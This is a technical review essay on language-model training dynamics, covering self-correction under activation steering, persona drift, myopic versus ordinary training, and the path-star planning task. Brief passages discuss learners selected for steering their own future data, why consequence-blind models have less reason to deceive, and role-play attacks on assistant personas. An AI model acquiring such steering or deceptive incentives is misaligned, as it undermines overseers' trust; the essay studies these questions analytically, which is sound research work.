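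Their measure of whether these regions are separate is weak. It divides the average squared distance between two models' endpoints by the spread of one model's endpoints around their centre, and they count any score above 1 as separation. But that distance already includes both models' spreads, so the score can't fall below 1, and two models with identical endpoints would score 2. The reported scores run from 1.50 to 4.08. The repeated runs are better evidence of separation. All of these models had also been through post-training, so the results can't show what a base model would do in conversation.

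An experimenter could tell useful recovery from being stuck by starting two runs on different subjects and disturbing both in the same way. If each returns to its own subject, something in the model or the text has preserved it. If both end in the same loop or exchange of gratitude, the model is stable only because it has stopped responding to what came before. Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, found that an index of how hidden states coordinate over time in GPT-2 Medium, a base model, was higher when prompts asked for reasoning than when they asked for endless repetition. They didn't test whether either pattern returns after a disturbance.

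### Returning to the task while steering continues

Some recoveries happen while the disturbance is still going on. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday and technical subjects while adding a direction for an unrelated concept to the hidden states at every token. In one run, they asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain probability while steering it towards body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!", and then gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability that still included a stray reference to optics.

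This was rare. Llama 3.3 70B started again in 7.4% of its steered answers and improved in 3.8%. Llama 3.1 8B and three Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, all improved in fewer than 1%. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 answers. The count covers only explicit restarts, so it excludes any answer in which a model drifted back to the subject without one.

McKenzie and colleagues then tested what triggered the model's restarts. With steering switched off, they gave Llama 3.3 70B the openings of its own derailed answers. It restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts succeeded. In a comparable set with steering on, it restarted in only 2 to 3% of cases and succeeded about half the time. The model can therefore detect the problem from its own text, without monitoring its hidden states, and steering interferes with the repair.

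It is harder to explain why the model stays on the subject after correcting itself. With the steering on, answers without an opening scored 8.7 out of 100 for relevance. A clean opening of the same length as the model's correction raised this to 30.4, while the model's own text after a correction scored 54.5. The correction seems to have an effect that ordinary text on the subject does not. However, the researchers selected episodes in which the correction had worked, which probably inflated the last figure.

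They also found 26 features of the hidden states that contribute to restarts. Removing them cut the rate of successful recovery from 3.8% to 2.8%, while removing random features of similar strength didn't reduce it. Some of the 26 were more active when the text was off topic and others when it was on topic, so they don't all simply detect off-topic text.

The experiment is good evidence that an existing model can correct its course under a lasting disturbance, at least occasionally. But all five models were instruction-tuned, so it doesn't show whether next-token training alone can produce this behaviour.

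Stability under steering can also come from the experimenter. In *Semantic Lenia* (Kayama, 2026), a constant push towards a concept quickly made the text repetitive. With an added controller that pulled the model towards the concept when it was far away and pushed it back when it came too close, runs lasted more than 150 steps without collapsing. The controller supplied the feedback, so these runs aren't evidence of a corrective loop in the model.

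### Drifting away from the assistant and back

Post-training gives a model a default character, the helpful assistant. If that character were an attractor, a model that drifted away from it should return by itself.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a direction in the hidden states that measures how assistant-like a model is. They tracked it through conversations of up to 15 turns in post-trained Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The models stayed assistant-like when helping with code or writing but became much less so in therapy-like conversations and in discussions about the nature of AI.

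The latest user message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in a model's position on this axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends much more on what the user has just said than on where the model was before. If a model returns to the assistant persona after a question about code, the question would then have caused the return, much as new observations brought the hare-tracking network back on course. Clamping the model's position on the axis cut harmful answers to role-play attacks by nearly 60%, but this control also comes from outside the model.

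Base models also contain the axis. Steering the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B along it made them more likely to describe themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. The researchers did not test whether a base model that leaves this region returns to it. A base model has no assistant character to return to, so the fair test would be whether it continues whichever character the text has established.

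Post-trained models aren't good at keeping an assigned role. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews studies in which models lost their role within eight rounds of conversation or gradually fell back on their default manner. In these cases the default behaves somewhat like an unwelcome attractor. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026), an agent that had been playing a character called Paul suddenly treated Paul as somebody else and denied that it could talk to the user on Discord. When the user contradicted it, it carried on as Paul. The paper includes a separate test of whether such a return restores the character or only the conversation.

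*ContextEcho* found drift in the opposite direction, away from the assistant, in models from ten organisations. The amount of drift varied a lot among the 23 models, and neither model family nor level of reasoning predicted it. Summarising the earlier session to save space didn't reliably reset the drift, but a single reminder message, again a correction from outside the model, largely restored the assistant's manner. The models were also continuing transcripts produced by other systems, so they were drifting in response to text they hadn't written.

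### What training on its own output adds

With teacher forcing, a model's response to its own mistakes depends largely on how it generalises, just as teacher forcing did not determine $k$ for the constant signal. Training the model on its own output includes those mistakes in the training data.

The classic method in robotics is DAgger, in which the learner acts and an expert labels each situation it reaches with what the expert would have done. Foster and colleagues explain that the benefit depends on how much one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over afterwards. If a run is worth 1,000 points and a single slip loses at most 5, the traditional guarantee improves 200-fold. If one slip can ruin the run, the guarantee doesn't improve at all.

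However, their own analysis finds that learning from an expert's live corrections has no guaranteed advantage over copying recordings, given the loss that language models use and no further assumptions about the set of candidate models. Rohatgi and colleagues' barrier also applies to these methods if they add up a loss for each step. The methods may still help in practice because of features that the theory leaves out.

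He and colleagues compared their ordinary models with ScratchGAN, which is trained without teacher forcing to generate text that is indistinguishable from human text. In most measurements, ScratchGAN predicted better after its own openings than after human ones, the reverse of what exposure bias would produce, because its training had exposed it to its own mistakes. However, its creators acknowledge that it writes worse overall than models trained by teacher forcing.

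Reinforcement learning goes further because it can reward the final result. A run in which the model repairs a mistake then scores better than one in which it doesn't, so training strengthens whatever led to the repair. Models trained this way to reason often stop and correct themselves in the middle of an answer.

Copying written corrections seems to be a poor substitute. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on artificial examples, each containing an off-topic start, an admission of error and a new attempt. They trained it only on the correction, by teacher forcing. With more of these examples, the model restarted more often under steering, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed flat. They tried only one training method and never trained with the steering switched on, so other methods might do better. Still, a recent base model trained on many reasoning traces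 could also learn to write "wait, that's not right" by copying, and its restarts would be little evidence of self-correction unless its second attempts were also better.

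## What the training signal rewards beyond the next token

Training a model only to predict the next token also trains its hidden states to help predict later tokens, because later positions use those states through attention. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) separated this effect from each position's training for its own prediction and measured how much difference it makes.

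### How a later loss reaches an earlier position

A transformer uses the same parameters, $\theta$, at every position. Suppose for a moment that each position $i$ has its own copy, $\theta_i$. The loss at position $j$, written $\ell_j$, then depends on the copies at positions 1 to $j$, since position $j$ can read hidden states from all of them. Adding up the losses and making the copies equal again splits the gradient into two sums:

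$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_i + \sum_{i<j} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

The left sum trains the computation at each position to improve the prediction there, and the right sum trains it to improve later predictions. Wu and colleagues call the terms in the right sum off-diagonal because they lie off the diagonal when the gradients are laid out in a grid with one row for each $i$ and one column for each $j$.

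Teacher forcing does not remove these terms, because the model still computes the hidden states at the supplied tokens, and gradient descent can make those states more useful to later positions.

A 64-token text has 64 terms on the diagonal and 2,016 off it. Even so, in saved checkpoints of Pythia-410M, a base model, the diagonal part of the gradient was larger than the off-diagonal part throughout training.

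Hidden states can help later predictions for two reasons. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one position because it will help later predictions, even though it does not help the present one. With breadcrumbs, the model computes something for the present prediction that also happens to help later ones.

To tell them apart, Wu and colleagues use myopic training, which deletes the off-diagonal terms. Later positions can still read earlier hidden states, but their losses no longer change how the model computes those states. A myopic model satisfies

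$$\tilde\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i \ell_i(\tilde\theta, \ldots, \tilde\theta, \theta)$$

Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, myopic training reaches a point where, with the past held fixed, no other parameters would make the present predictions better on average. One of these conditions is a bowl-shaped loss, which real neural networks don't have.

A small example illustrates the myopia gap. Suppose an early position has room for a single number $w$. The early position's own loss is $w^2$, which is lowest at $w = 0$, and a later position's loss is $3(w-1)^2$, which is lowest at $w = 1$. Ordinary training minimises the sum of the two losses and settles at $w = 0.75$, where the total is 0.75. Myopic training ignores the later position's loss and settles at $w = 0$, where the total is 3. The myopia gap is the difference between these totals, 2.25.

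The local myopia bonus measures how much higher the ordinary model's loss is at the current position because training also rewards helping later ones. At $w = 0.75$ the early position's own loss is 0.56. That loss could be zero if $w$ were chosen for that position alone, so the bonus is 0.56. If the same $w$ were best for both positions, the gap and the bonus would both be zero, and everything useful to the later position would be a breadcrumb.

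### Tasks that need preparation

Wu and colleagues designed one task so that a small model could hardly solve it without pre-caching. At each position $n$ the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch that is on with probability $p$. If the switch is off, the model only has to output $x_n$. If it is on, the correct output is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i})$$

The value $\sin(10x_n)$ isn't used at position $n$ but may be needed at any of the next ten positions. A two-layer transformer can compute each sine at the position where its number appears, then fetch ten of these values and add them. Otherwise, it has to compute ten sines at once in a single layer.

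The table gives the loss divided by $p$. A model that always outputs zero scores 1.26.

| Training | $p = 0.01$ | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.3$ | $p = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

The model trained ordinarily nearly solves the task, while the model trained myopically does little or no better than always answering zero. A linear probe could read $\sin(10x_n)$ from the ordinary model's hidden state after the first layer. The probe couldn't have computed the sine from $x_n$ on its own, because $x_n$ and $\sin(10x_n)$ have almost no linear relationship.

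The first column is the most surprising. With $p = 0.01$, there is a 90% chance that none of the next ten switches is on, so most of the prepared values are never used. Gradient descent still produced a model that prepares them, because preparing them barely worsens the present prediction.

These models output numbers that are separate from their input, so this isn't quite next-token training, but the gradient has the same two parts. The stored sine is a fact about the past, saved in a form that later positions can use. It doesn't predict the numbers to come, which are random, so pre-caching can occur without lookahead.

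Multiplication is closer to text, because the model writes the answer one digit at a time. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small networks from scratch to multiply numbers of up to eight digits. For a four-digit number times an eight-digit number, the ordinary model got 99% of answers exactly right and the myopic model got 26%.

They also trained models on numbers of up to five digits, padded with zeros to a length of either five or ten. A padding zero is trivial to predict, so the model could use the computation at that position for something else. The ordinary model did better with the longer padding, reaching 99% on products of two five-digit numbers. The myopic model fell from 39% to 5%. Its training did not reward working on the product while predicting zeros, and the extra tokens probably made the relevant digits harder to find.

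### How much ordinary text rewards it

The gap was much smaller for ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter base models with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 4.6 million passages, each cut to 64 tokens.

| Training | Loss per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Present position only, past hidden states from the ordinary model | 3.26 |
| No access to the past | 5.33 |

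Seeing earlier tokens lowers the ordinary model's loss by 2.05 and the myopic model's by 1.93, or 94% as much. The difference, 0.12, is the myopia gap. At this size, breadcrumbs therefore provide nearly all the benefit of earlier hidden states.

The third row gives a local myopia bonus of 0.02. To measure it, the researchers froze the ordinary model and trained a separate model only to make the present prediction, using the frozen model's hidden states for earlier positions. The separate model did not have to help with later predictions, but it did only slightly better than the ordinary one. The bonus is defined by the best possible replacement, which a single training run may not find, so the true figure could be somewhat higher.

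The gap between the myopic model and the ordinary one varied with position in the passage, which an average doesn't show. On text from books, the myopic model predicted better at the start, where it could devote all its computation to the next token. It soon fell behind as the preceding text grew, because it hadn't processed that text in a way that prepared for later predictions. The gap might therefore be wider in passages longer than the 64 tokens tested, which is only a few sentences. Passages this short also can't reveal preparation for something a page later.

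Larger models seem to depend more on pre-caching. Wu and colleagues continued training Pythia base models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 10 million passages of 64 tokens, either ordinarily or myopically. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap in loss between the two methods grew with model size.

These runs started from ordinarily trained checkpoints because the dataset was too small to train the larger models from scratch. The models therefore began with any pre-caching they had already learned. Myopic training removed the signal that had maintained it but may not have erased it, in which case the measured gap is too small. The largest model also trained for about 156,000 steps, compared with about 20,000 for the smallest, though at a lower learning rate. Part of the gap's growth with model size could come from the larger models having more steps to lose what they had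 learned.

A 2023 forum post, *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, reports a similar trend without this complication. Its author and colleagues trained four ordinary and four myopic transformers, with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on the same data. Myopia reduced performance very little in the smallest model and more in the larger ones. The post gives no figures, and its author cautions against treating these informal runs as strong evidence. But two groups with different set-ups found that the gap grows with model size, so the small gap in GPT-2 is a poor guide to the gap in models thousands of times larger.

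### Information that spreads because positions share parameters

A feature that is useless for the present prediction can arise without pre-caching, through what Rofin and colleagues call circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so if gradient descent builds a circuit because it helps at position 40, the same circuit also runs at position 12, whether or not its result is useful there.

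*How LLMs are and are not myopic* presents one finding as a sign of pre-caching, but the finding has another possible explanation. When a model reads "The Eiffel Tower", it starts retrieving facts such as the tower's location, although the next word is probably "is". The model may be preparing for a later question, or it may be running a circuit learned from other texts, where the location helps predict the very next word.

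To compare these influences, Rofin and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next move in random games of Othello. They divided the occupied squares into those whose colour affects which moves are legal next and those whose colour doesn't. They then retrained the model from the same starting point, with the games in the same order, and added up how far each part of the gradient pushed it towards representing each square.

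For squares that didn't matter to the next move, the direct push was indistinguishable from zero, with a 95% interval of −4.7 to 2.7. Pre-caching contributed between 0.6 and 3.1, and circuit sharing between 2.9 and 9.9. Both therefore contributed to the model's representation of these squares, sharing apparently more so, though this result comes from one small network.

Some circuits do need pre-caching. In another task, a model reads ten random tokens and then has to continue with whichever token most often followed "A". At each position, it must first record whether the previous token was "A", which doesn't help predict the next random token. A second attention layer must later combine these records. Myopic models never learned this. In ordinary text, though, the previous word often helps predict the next one, so the same record could be a breadcrumb.

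Rofin and colleagues also trained tiny base models on children's stories. The myopia gap was far larger than in GPT-2, with a loss of 3.29 under myopic training and 2.53 under ordinary training. Yet probes detected parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well in both. Of the features they tested, only a token's position in the story relied heavily on pre-caching.

I would not read the whole of that gap as pre-caching.

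The two groups seem to have blocked the gradient at different points. Wu and colleagues let later losses train the parameters that turn an earlier hidden state into keys and values, which attention uses to retrieve information. Rofin and colleagues describe blocking the gradient after the keys and values, so their myopic models were also trained less to retrieve earlier information. Some of the 0.76 may therefore reflect poor retrieval rather than missing preparation.

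### Three senses of myopia

*How LLMs are and are not myopic* distinguishes three meanings of "myopic". A model is cognitively myopic if its computation takes no account of later text. It is value-myopic if everything it computes serves to make its current prediction accurate. It is consequence-blind if it selects its output without regard to that output's effects.

Next-token training can reward a model for looking ahead. Working out how the opponent will reply helps the model predict a strong chess player's next move, so the loss on that move alone rewards doing so, even under myopic training. Lookahead can therefore exist without pre-caching, and the stored sines are an example of the reverse.

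Rofin and colleagues found signs of this separation in Gemma 2 2B, a base model. They removed one feature at a time from a hidden state and compared the effects on the next prediction and on later ones. Separately, they trained linear maps that used the same hidden states to predict tokens up to five places further ahead. Features that mainly affected later predictions contributed less to these maps than features that mainly affected the next prediction.

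They call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs, and it does suggest that much of what a linear map can read about later tokens is a by-product. But a linear map is used to identify particular tokens. A feature that tracks how many brackets are open in a program could affect many later predictions without pointing to any one token, and the map would not detect it. Features with very high or very low ratios were more often related to code or formal structure.

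Next-token training doesn't produce value myopia either, because of the off-diagonal terms. Consequence-blindness is different, and Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher in decision theory, shows why in a comment on the post. His toy model predicts two items in order, $z_1$ and then $z_2$, from an input $x$. An encoder $f$ first turns $x$ into an internal representation, which two separate predictors then use:

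$$y = f(x), \qquad \hat z_1 = g_1(y), \qquad \hat z_2 = g_2(y, z_1)$$

As in teacher forcing, $g_2$ receives the true $z_1$, not the guess $\hat z_1$. Training adjusts $g_1$ to reduce the loss on $z_1$, $g_2$ to reduce the loss on $z_2$, and $f$ to reduce both.

The encoder $f$ isn't value-myopic. If $y$ has limited capacity, $f$ may give up some accuracy on $z_1$ to keep information that helps with $z_2$, especially when $z_1$ is easy. With unlimited capacity, it wouldn't need to make this trade-off. The encoder corresponds to a transformer's hidden states, which serve both present and later predictions.

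Training gives the predictor $g_1$ no such incentive. Suppose $x$ is 10, $z_1$ is the tenth Fibonacci number, 55, and $z_2$ is the eleventh, 89. Each Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it, so $g_1$ could encode the ninth, 34, in the decimals of its answer by outputting 55.0000000000034. Then $g_2$ would only have to add 55 and 34. But during training $g_2$ receives the true value, 55, instead of $g_1$'s answer. The extra digits only make the first prediction slightly worse, so training removes them.

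In a transformer, later positions use the hidden states of earlier ones, so training can make those states more useful for later predictions. Under teacher forcing, the model's output doesn't affect later predictions because each input token comes from the training text. The system therefore learns to prepare information for later predictions, but not to produce output that makes them easier.

### Why fixed text does not reward steering

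Minimising prediction error on fixed training text doesn't reward a model for learning to write predictable text, as a calculation shows. Suppose that after a certain opening, half of all texts continue with "yes" and half with "no". "Yes" is always followed by a full stop, while "no" is followed by one of eight equally likely words.

A model that predicts these proportions correctly has an average loss of 0.69 on the first word and 1.04 on the second, or 1.73 in total. If it instead gives "yes" a probability of 90%, its loss on the first word rises to 1.20. Its loss on the second stays at 1.04, because half of the texts still contain "no", so the total rises by 0.51.

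In free-running generation, the biased model would produce more predictable text, but training on fixed text never measures this. For the same reason, such training doesn't reward a model for choosing a word that would bring its own text back on course.

Consequence-blind training doesn't limit what a model can imitate. The post notes that a model predicting people who seek power will write power-seeking actions, and a model predicting a novelist may plant a clue that matters forty pages later. The novelist chose the clue for its consequences, but training rewards the model for predicting the novelist's words, whether or not the clue ever matters in the model's own text.

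This claim is about what training rewards, and a trained model could still behave differently. Safety researchers are interested in myopia partly because a model that ignored the consequences of its outputs would have less reason to deceive.

### When predictions change the data

The argument depends on the text staying the same whatever the model predicts. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson analyse what happens when a prediction influences the event it concerns. Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability $p$ that a bank will fail, and customers' reactions change the true probability to $q(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p$. The loss is $L = (p - y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it doesn't.

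Two ways of training the forecaster give different gradients:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q(p)}\big[\nabla_p L(p, y)\big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \nabla_p\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q(p)}\big[L(p, y)\big]$$

The left side shows ordinary gradient training, which treats each outcome as fixed and adjusts the prediction to fit it better. The forecast moves towards $q(p)$ and settles at 0.5, where the prediction is accurate and the average loss is 0.25. On the right side, the gradient also includes the effect of the prediction on the outcome, as it does in policy-gradient methods, a common form of reinforcement learning. Here a forecaster that starts below 0.5 moves down to 0. The bank then fails 20% of the time, so the forecast is wrong, but the average loss is only 0.2.

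Ordinary gradient training can fail to account for the effects of a model's predictions, even when those predictions affect later data. Selection between models can make these effects count. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, gave a simple predictor two random targets, both with an average of zero. Without influencing the targets, the best prediction for each was zero. But if the model predicted more than 0.5 for one target, the other would stop varying at the next step and become easy to predict.

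Predictors trained by gradient descent almost never made their own future data easier to predict. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. In large populations, the learners often did make their future data easier, because selection favoured those that had done so, even though the loss was the same. These were tiny predictors, not language models. Selection could not favour this behaviour in training on a fixed collection of text, because no prediction changes the text.

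Language models increasingly train on text that language models wrote. If the next model simply trains on a random sample of its predecessor's output, that text is fixed by the time training starts, so the gradient still doesn't reward steering. In the "yes" and "no" example, whether a model wrote "yes" 50% or 90% of the time, its successor would learn the same proportion, apart from chance variation. Any habit can persist this way, and prediction error alone doesn't favour one habit over another.

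Filtering training data can reward a word for the text that follows it. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of texts containing "yes" and "no", and people keep every "yes" text but discard half the "no" texts. Two-thirds of the next training set then contains "yes". The next model still learns by teacher forcing, but its data now favours first words that were more often followed by "yes". Developers deliberately do much the same thing when they train a model on its own best answers.

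*How LLMs are and are not myopic* argues that if a model has grounds to believe it is producing the text rather than reading someone else's, the correct prediction depends on what the model itself will do, and many different predictions would be correct if it made them. The post also reports that larger models often recognise that they are generating text, because their output drifts away from anything in the training data. A commenter doubted that base models do this without prompting, and the replies cited experience but no measurements.

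Reinforcement learning ends consequence-blindness, because the reward for a whole answer changes the probability of every token in it. If the reward were the predictability of the text, the model in the example would earn more by writing "yes" more often. Its average loss on its own text is 1.73 when it writes "yes" 50% of the time and 0.53 when it does so 90% of the time. Developers usually reward other things, such as a correct solution or a program that passes its tests, but an early token gets credit for its effects in the same way.

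## A planning task that teacher forcing fails to teach

Next-token training can reward a model for looking ahead without teaching it how. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) showed this with a small puzzle, the path-star task. Their models learned every token of the answer except the one that needed lookahead, so training never produced the accurate predictor that the compounding-error argument depends on.

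### The token that needs lookahead

Take a graph with two arms leading out from a start, S:

$$S \to a \to b \to G \qquad\qquad S \to c \to d \to H$$

The prompt lists the six edges in random order, followed by the start, S, and the goal, G. After S, the correct answer is a, b, G. In the real task the nodes are numbers, reassigned at random for each graph, so remembering earlier graphs doesn't help.

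A person would probably work backwards from G. The node before G is b, and the node before b is a, so the path begins with a. With teacher forcing, the model has an easier method for most of the answer. When it predicts the second node, its input already contains a, so it can follow the only edge in the prompt that leaves a, which leads to b. It can get from b to G the same way, and neither step uses the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner.

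The shortcut fails for a, because two edges leave S. A model that gives a and c equal probability has a loss of 0.69 on that token and almost none on the others. Solving the puzzle would remove the 0.69, so the loss does reward lookahead, but gradient descent gets little signal towards that solution. Early in training, the model could have learned to trace the whole arm from its errors at b and G, which could also have shaped earlier hidden states because the training isn't myopic. Once the model has the shortcut, those errors are close to zero and provide almost no training signal.

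To solve the remaining problem, the model has to find the node before G and then the node before that. If it gets only one of these steps right, it still has to guess. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under certain assumptions, the time needed to learn from the first node alone grows exponentially with the number of steps. If each step could be any of four operations, two steps allow 16 combinations and ten steps allow about a million.

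### What the models learned

Bachmann and Nagarajan used up to 200,000 training graphs of each shape, where a graph had 2 to 20 arms, and tested the models on new graphs of the same shape. They trained a 12-layer transformer and Mamba, a recurrent architecture, from scratch. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a base model, by teacher forcing. None of these models was trained with reinforcement learning.

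On new graphs, all three models chose the right arm only as often as chance, getting about half the paths right with two arms, a fifth with five and a tenth with ten. They failed even where they had fitted the training graphs perfectly, so they must have memorised the first node of each one. Training the models that needed less compute for up to 500 passes through the data didn't help. Since Mamba also failed, the cause isn't specific to transformers.

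To check for the shortcut, the researchers forced the models to take a randomly chosen first node. A model using the shortcut would continue from c to d and H, whatever the goal. The models followed the forced arm almost every time, except on graphs with 20 arms, which they struggled to fit even in training. This isn't a fair test of whether the models can recover from a disturbance, because no edge leads from the c arm back to G.

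The researchers also gave the small transformer the correct first node and let it write the rest. It completed nearly every path, even those 40 nodes long. If the failures came from errors building up, accuracy would have fallen sharply on long paths.

### Reversing the answer and removing the correct prefix

Two changes to training confirm this explanation. One reverses the answer, so the model writes G, b, a. The other, teacherless training, replaces the answer in the model's input with identical dummy tokens but still scores the model on the real answer. The table shows the easiest way to predict each node of the small graph.

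| Node | Teacher forcing | Reversed answer | Teacherless training |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Two lookups back from G | One lookup back from b | Two lookups back from G |
| b | One lookup forward from a | One lookup back from G | One lookup back from G |
| G | One lookup forward from b | Copy from the question | Copy from the question |

When the answer was reversed, even the models trained from scratch learned the task with the same loss and teacher forcing, so they could evidently learn each lookup. But reversal removes the need for lookahead instead of teaching it, because the model has already written b by the time it has to write a.

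Teacherless training keeps *a* first in the sequence and makes finding *b* a useful step towards finding *a*. When GPT-2 Large learned a five-arm graph this way, its accuracy rose first on the nodes nearest the goal, as though it were working backwards. A model that succeeds has to work out the whole path before writing the first node, which is lookahead in the full sense. However, according to Frydenlund (2024), *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, the method worked in only 5 of 15 reported experiments. In most of the others, the models couldn't even fit the training data.

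### Why the first node is so hard

Frydenlund repeated the original experiment with a six-layer transformer and two million graphs, running each setting 11 times. No run learned the task on graphs with two to five arms, but every run learned the reversed version. Every run still failed when Frydenlund trained the model to predict only the first node, which removes the shortcut because there are no later nodes to predict. The shortcut therefore hurts training by using up the signal from the later nodes, leaving only the first node, which is hard to learn to predict even on its own.

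A transformer can represent a solution. Frydenlund proved this by writing one in a programming language whose operations correspond to transformer layers. The solution is awkward because information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the model needs two rules for connecting the edge from a to b with the edge from b to G, depending on which appears first.

When Frydenlund kept each arm's edges together and put the question before the graph, every run succeeded. But a model can easily solve that version by finding G in the list and counting back a fixed number of places. The result shows that shuffling the edges is part of the difficulty, but not that the model learned to trace a path.

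A later paper, Frydenlund (2025), *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, gives better evidence that teacher forcing can teach the task. Small transformers trained from scratch on a constant supply of new graphs still failed the standard version, even with only nine nodes. Several changes made it learnable:

- hiding or randomising some of the answer tokens in the input
- training the model to rank all the nodes still to come
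- training on branching trees and testing on plain arms
- naming a random node on the arm as the goal
- mixing arms of different lengths

The last two matter most for the question about next-token training, because they alter only the data. In the small graph, the goal would sometimes be b, and the model could then find a with one lookup. Once it has learned that, it needs only one more lookup when the goal is G. The shortcut is still available, so Frydenlund concludes that the model needs practice on smaller pieces of the same problem.

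None of the changes worked reliably as the arms became longer or more numerous. Whether they worked also depended on the details of training. Naming a random node as the goal worked in only 3 of 20 runs under the original conditions, which used a fixed dataset and put the question after the graph.

Frydenlund also doubts that the task measures planning. In one experiment, the model first had to write down which first node belonged with which end node, such as a with G and c with H. This pairing requires no choice between arms, yet only 4 of 80 runs solved the task. The models could usually list the first nodes and the end nodes, but not match them. They seem to have difficulty following several links in one pass, whatever the result is used for. This is still a failure of lookahead, because following the links without writing them out is computation about later tokens, but the cause may not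 be specific to lookahead.

### The same task with the graph in the weights

A model can also learn a graph during training instead of reading it in the prompt. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers and Mamba models from scratch on a single very large path-star graph. Some training examples gave a node and asked for a neighbour, until the models had memorised every edge. Others gave the end of an arm and asked for the full path from the centre. The test used arms whose full paths were not in the training data.

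Both kinds of model succeeded at this task, even on massive graphs, although it looks harder than the original because the model has to recall the edges as well as connect them. Nagarajan had helped design the original task as one that next-token training would fail.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues attribute the success to how the models stored the graph. The models represented nodes as points in a space where nodes on the same arm lie close together, even if they had never appeared in the same example. In the small graph, a would lie nearer to G than c would, so the model could choose the first node by comparing two distances, without tracing the arm. A model that stored the edges as a list would have to connect them one by one, and learning to do that should take exponentially long.

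A graph in the prompt can't help the model build such a map during training, because the same number refers to a different node in the next prompt. Facts about the real world are more stable. A model trained on thousands of texts about Paris could place the Louvre near the Seine without working out the connection each time. But the evidence for this kind of multi-step inference comes from artificial graphs, and results on ordinary language have been mixed.

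This important counterexample shows that next-token training can produce a model whose first token depends correctly on a goal many steps away, even when that token is the only one without an easy shortcut. The result did require carefully arranged data, and on large graphs the models had to be given each edge in both directions.

### Training on several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction adds outputs that use the same hidden state to predict later tokens. At S, the model would have to predict a, b and G together. It can't use a to find b, because a isn't in its input yet, so the training signal for b again favours working backwards from the goal.

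*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that multi-token prediction taught transformers to solve a small two-arm graph on which next-token training failed. The paper also introduces a branching tree in which the previous node never determines the next one, so the Clever Hans cheat doesn't work. Next-token training began to teach planning on this tree, though multi-token prediction still did better. One likely reason for the progress is that the last fork on a path needs little lookahead and the first needs a lot, so the data include smaller problems that the star graph lacks.

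*Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that multi-token prediction also failed on a graph with five arms of length five, even with four outputs. A model trained to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they would appear got every test graph right. Ranking may be easier to learn because the model doesn't have to predict exactly which token comes four places later.

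*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that three methods of this kind made models noticeably worse at predicting the next token. A hidden state has limited capacity, and the extra objectives use some of it, leaving less for next-token prediction.

### Looking ahead before each token

Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking into the Future*, give the model extra steps in which to look ahead. Before it writes a token, the model feeds its last hidden state back in as if it were a new input, and repeats this $\tau$ times without writing anything. This produces a series of hidden states $z_1, \ldots, z_\tau$. Training adds a loss that makes the $j$-th of them predict the token $j$ places ahead:

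$$-\sum_{j=1}^{\tau} \log p(x_{i+j} \mid x_1 \ldots x_i,\; z_1 \ldots z_\tau)$$

Each of these states can attend to all the others, so what the model computes about a later token can change its prediction of the next token before it outputs one.

Sudoku shows why this might help. Suppose the first empty cell could be 1 or 3, but a later cell in the same row can only be 3. The first cell must then be 1, and a model that fills the cells in order has to work that out before it writes anything.

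Noci and colleagues trained two-layer transformers from scratch on four kinds of puzzle. One comparison model received the same number of "pause" tokens, blank inputs that let it do more computation without having to predict later tokens. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles solved.

| Training | 4×4 Sudoku | 9×9 Sudoku | Graph questions | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token training | 78.0 | 12.5 | 80.5 | 18.5 |
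| With pause tokens | 86.0 | 12.5 | 82.5 | 19.5 |
| Latent lookahead | 93.5 | 35.5 | 91.8 | 21.5 |

The full-size Sudoku result is the most convincing. About 142 of the 400 held-out puzzles were solved instead of 50, and pause tokens made no difference. The maze result is weak because a gain of three percentage points on about 200 mazes is only six more mazes.

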